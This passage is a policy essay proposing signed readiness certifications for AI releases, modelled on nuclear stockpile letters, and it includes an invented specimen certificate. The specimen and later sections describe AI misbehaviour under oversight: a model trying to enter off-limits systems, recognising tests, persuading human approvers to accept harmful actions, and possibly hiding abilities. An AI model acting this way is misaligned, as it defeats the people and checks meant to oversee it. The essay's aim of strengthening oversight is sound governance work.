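The safety officer should send the letter to the official, the state institute and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time. Under the stockpile law, Congress may wait more than three months for letters that the Secretaries already have, and an AI release decision would be made long before then. The company and the official could add comments but not change the text.

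Congress would need this right even more if the government were the customer. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee government uses of AI, many of which are secret. Delivering a letter would solve the access problem, but the committees would also need a few technical staff who could understand it.

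Some details, such as how to get around a safeguard, would have to stay secret. But the main findings, the limits and the list of things nobody could assess should be public. Los Alamos National Laboratory says several of the early stockpile letters were unclassified and only a few pages long, so even nuclear weapons did not always require complete secrecy. A public summary should use the signer's own words, because a company's publicity staff might otherwise leave out the doubts.

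The company should also keep any draft that people outside the signer's office saw, in case an executive demands changes the night before.

### If the signer refuses

A signer who thinks a system is not ready should still have to write a letter explaining why. The company could ask the official to approve the release anyway, but the official would have to read the refusal first and publish the reasons for overruling it. Giving the signer an absolute veto would be simpler, but it would let a company employee make a government decision, which could cause the same constitutional problem as allowing a laboratory director to remove a warhead from the stockpile.

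A missing letter should block a release. If it counted as approval, a company could leave the post empty, overload the signer with work or withhold results until the deadline passed. For a model already in use, a missing letter should trigger a hearing within days, and the official should be able to suspend the riskiest uses in the meantime. Automatically shutting down the whole model might harm hospitals or other customers that depend on it.

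The official also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days to decide on a release. If the official missed it, the release would still wait, but the official would have to explain the delay to Congress. Approving releases automatically after a missed deadline would reward a government for hiring too few experts to finish the reviews on time.

### Protecting the signer

The signer should have the protections on the independence checklist for laboratory directors, such as a requirement that Congress receive written reasons before a removal takes effect. AI companies also need a rule on shares, because a safety officer who owned $5 million of company stock would gain $500,000 if a release raised its price by 10%, a larger conflict than most annual bonuses would create. The signer should receive a fixed salary, sell any shares before taking the post, and wait a few years after leaving it before taking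 another job at the company.

Other employees need a way to disagree with the signer. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews a technical dispute and the employee can appeal. A representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. She distinguishes this process from a channel that only informs leaders of a concern, because leaders would have little obligation to respond.

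She also thinks whistleblower law may require too much certainty. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger," but the size and timing of an AI danger may be hard to prove. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That standard would protect some people who turned out to be wrong, but this seems acceptable if it lets us hear from those who are right.

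### What the official decides

Aschenbrenner describes a dilemma that a certification would have to handle. In his scenario, measurements of a new model look ambiguous and a three-month delay might clarify them, but intelligence suggests that China has stolen the previous model and is racing ahead. He doubts that years of careful evaluations and safety standards would be enough, and compares the work to fighting a war.

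The signer can report how ambiguous the measurements are and what three more months would probably reveal. An official should decide whether that knowledge is worth the risk of falling behind, because that is a political judgment. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* seems to accept the general principle. It argues that no single developer or interest group should decide how fast AI advances, and that the choice belongs to "democratic processes."

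Congress could give the decision to a single official or to a board. A single official would be clearly accountable for a bad decision but might be easier to pressure. A board of experts would probably understand the evidence better. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, though she admits the line between them is unclear. Fear of a competitor could make board members accept more risk without realizing it.

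Her distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions suggests a compromise. A Senate-confirmed official could decide on ordinary releases, which the company can withdraw. Publishing the weights, or giving a system control that people could not easily take back, should require both the official's approval and a supermajority of an expert board.

### A one-page specimen

Everything in this example is invented, including the test results.

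| Readiness certification | Juniper 2.1, Example Developer, Inc. |
|---|---|
| Version | File fingerprint ending 4f9c; web browser and code tools enabled |
| Proposed uses | Office work for business customers, supervised and unsupervised, on the company's servers |
| Official's limit | The model tries to enter off-limits systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks when it works unsupervised |
| **Finding** | **Ready for supervised use, in which a person approves every action outside the customer's own files. Not ready for unsupervised use.** |
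| Off-limits systems | No attempts in 3,000 simulated tasks. This supports a rate below about 1 in 1,000, but not the official's limit. |
| Attacks on safeguards | Testers got past the filters twice in 600 hours. After repairs, they failed in another 300 hours. |
| Recognition of tests | The model wrote that it might be in a test in 7% of tasks. It may have recognized others without writing so. |
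| Challenge | The state institute found that people approved 4 of 20 harmful actions when the model gave a persuasive reason. It advises delaying supervised use too. |
| Signer's reply | The company has added a warning to the approval screen. Nobody has tested whether the warning helps. |
| Could not assess | Tasks longer than two days; whether the model hid an ability; what thieves could do with the weights |
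| Obstacles | The signer asked for nine weeks of testing and got six. |
| Necessary test | About 30,000 new simulated tasks before unsupervised use, which would take five weeks |
| Expires | In 90 days, or when anyone changes the model, its tools or its safeguards |
| Signed | Chief safety officer, who owns no company shares |

The signer refuses to approve unsupervised use even though the model passed all 3,000 tasks. A model that misbehaved once in 5,000 tasks, twice the permitted rate, would have about a 55% chance of doing the same:

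(1 − 1/5,000)^3,000 = about 0.55

A model with a failure rate at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 tasks with no failures allowed. The result would be reliable only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real use.

The decision on supervised use is difficult because the institute has shown that human approval is a weak safeguard, and the signer's reply doesn't address this. A sensible official would probably wait for a test of the new warning. The official should also reconsider the limit. If customers gave the model a million unsupervised tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 daily attempts to enter off-limits systems.

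### Three ways it could fail

**A vague standard.** If the official had asked only for an "acceptably low" rate of misbehavior, the signer could have called 3,000 clean tests acceptable and approved unsupervised use without lying. An international project can have a similar problem. Forethought's draft treaty defines a safe model partly as one that developers have "extensively tested and evaluated" to minimize the risk of losing control. A model could meet the literal wording of that part of the definition and fail every test.

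Without a standard, a government can also end up refusing everything. Hyperdimensional's 2026 commentary *What Should Be Done* describes the US administration revoking public access to Anthropic's Fable model and apparently asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies. The writer complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission for a broad release. In national security, the pressure may instead be to approve models too readily. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that weak methods for judging the risk of general-purpose models in that field could start a race to the bottom.

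A challenger that depends on the developer can miss problems without being dishonest. In the specimen, the institute found the problem with human approval because it ran its own experiment. If the developer had paid for the review and chosen the tests, the institute might have repeated the 3,000 simulated tasks and agreed with the signer. A reviewer that relies on a company for access to its next model also has a reason to avoid a dispute over the current one.

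The choice of reviewer therefore needs rules. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes Executive Order 14409 for creating a "trusted partner" title that has no established criteria. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate qualified federally funded research centers as outside assessors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, would publish criteria based on what trusted partners do.

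An official with two employees, no access to the model and 40 letters to read in a month will probably countersign whatever the signer recommends. The public will then see a government decision that the company made in practice, and the official and the company will each be able to blame the other if something goes wrong.

To prevent this, the official should have to say which conclusions government staff checked themselves. Congress could also track how often the official asked for another test or disagreed with a signer. A year of approvals with no questions would be suspicious, even if every system had worked well.

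### Would a certificate create false assurance?

The most serious objection is that a signature would make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet build a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A customer who sees the word "certified" is unlikely to read the list of things the signer could not assess, and a company could use the certificate in its advertising or as a defense in court.

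The stockpile letters already have this problem. Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'* (2025) shows Laura McGill reviewing her letter above a caption about certifying that the weapons are safe, secure, reliable and effective. She may have excellent reasons for her confidence, but the public cannot read any doubts in her letter because they are classified.

One reply is that companies already give this assurance when they release a model, because customers assume that somebody responsible thought it was safe enough. Customers could learn from a certification who that person was, what they tested and what they did not know. One advantage of the specimen is that it is less reassuring than a typical product announcement.

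AI signers would also regularly get evidence of whether they were right, which weapons directors almost never do. Suppose a signer estimates that a model will try to enter off-limits systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If monitors find 400 attempts in the first million tasks, the estimate was at least four times too low. After a few releases, Congress would know which signers were overconfident. But such evidence would not help with a rare catastrophe, because the first failure could be the one the certification was supposed to prevent.

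The objection is partly right for that kind of risk. If signers cannot tell whether a very capable model is hiding its abilities, careful drafting will not make their approval trustworthy. They should refuse to sign, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her standard would probably lead to pauses for this reason. A government that is not prepared to wait when signers refuse should not create the certificate, because people would rely on it most heavily in the cases that signers were least able to judge.
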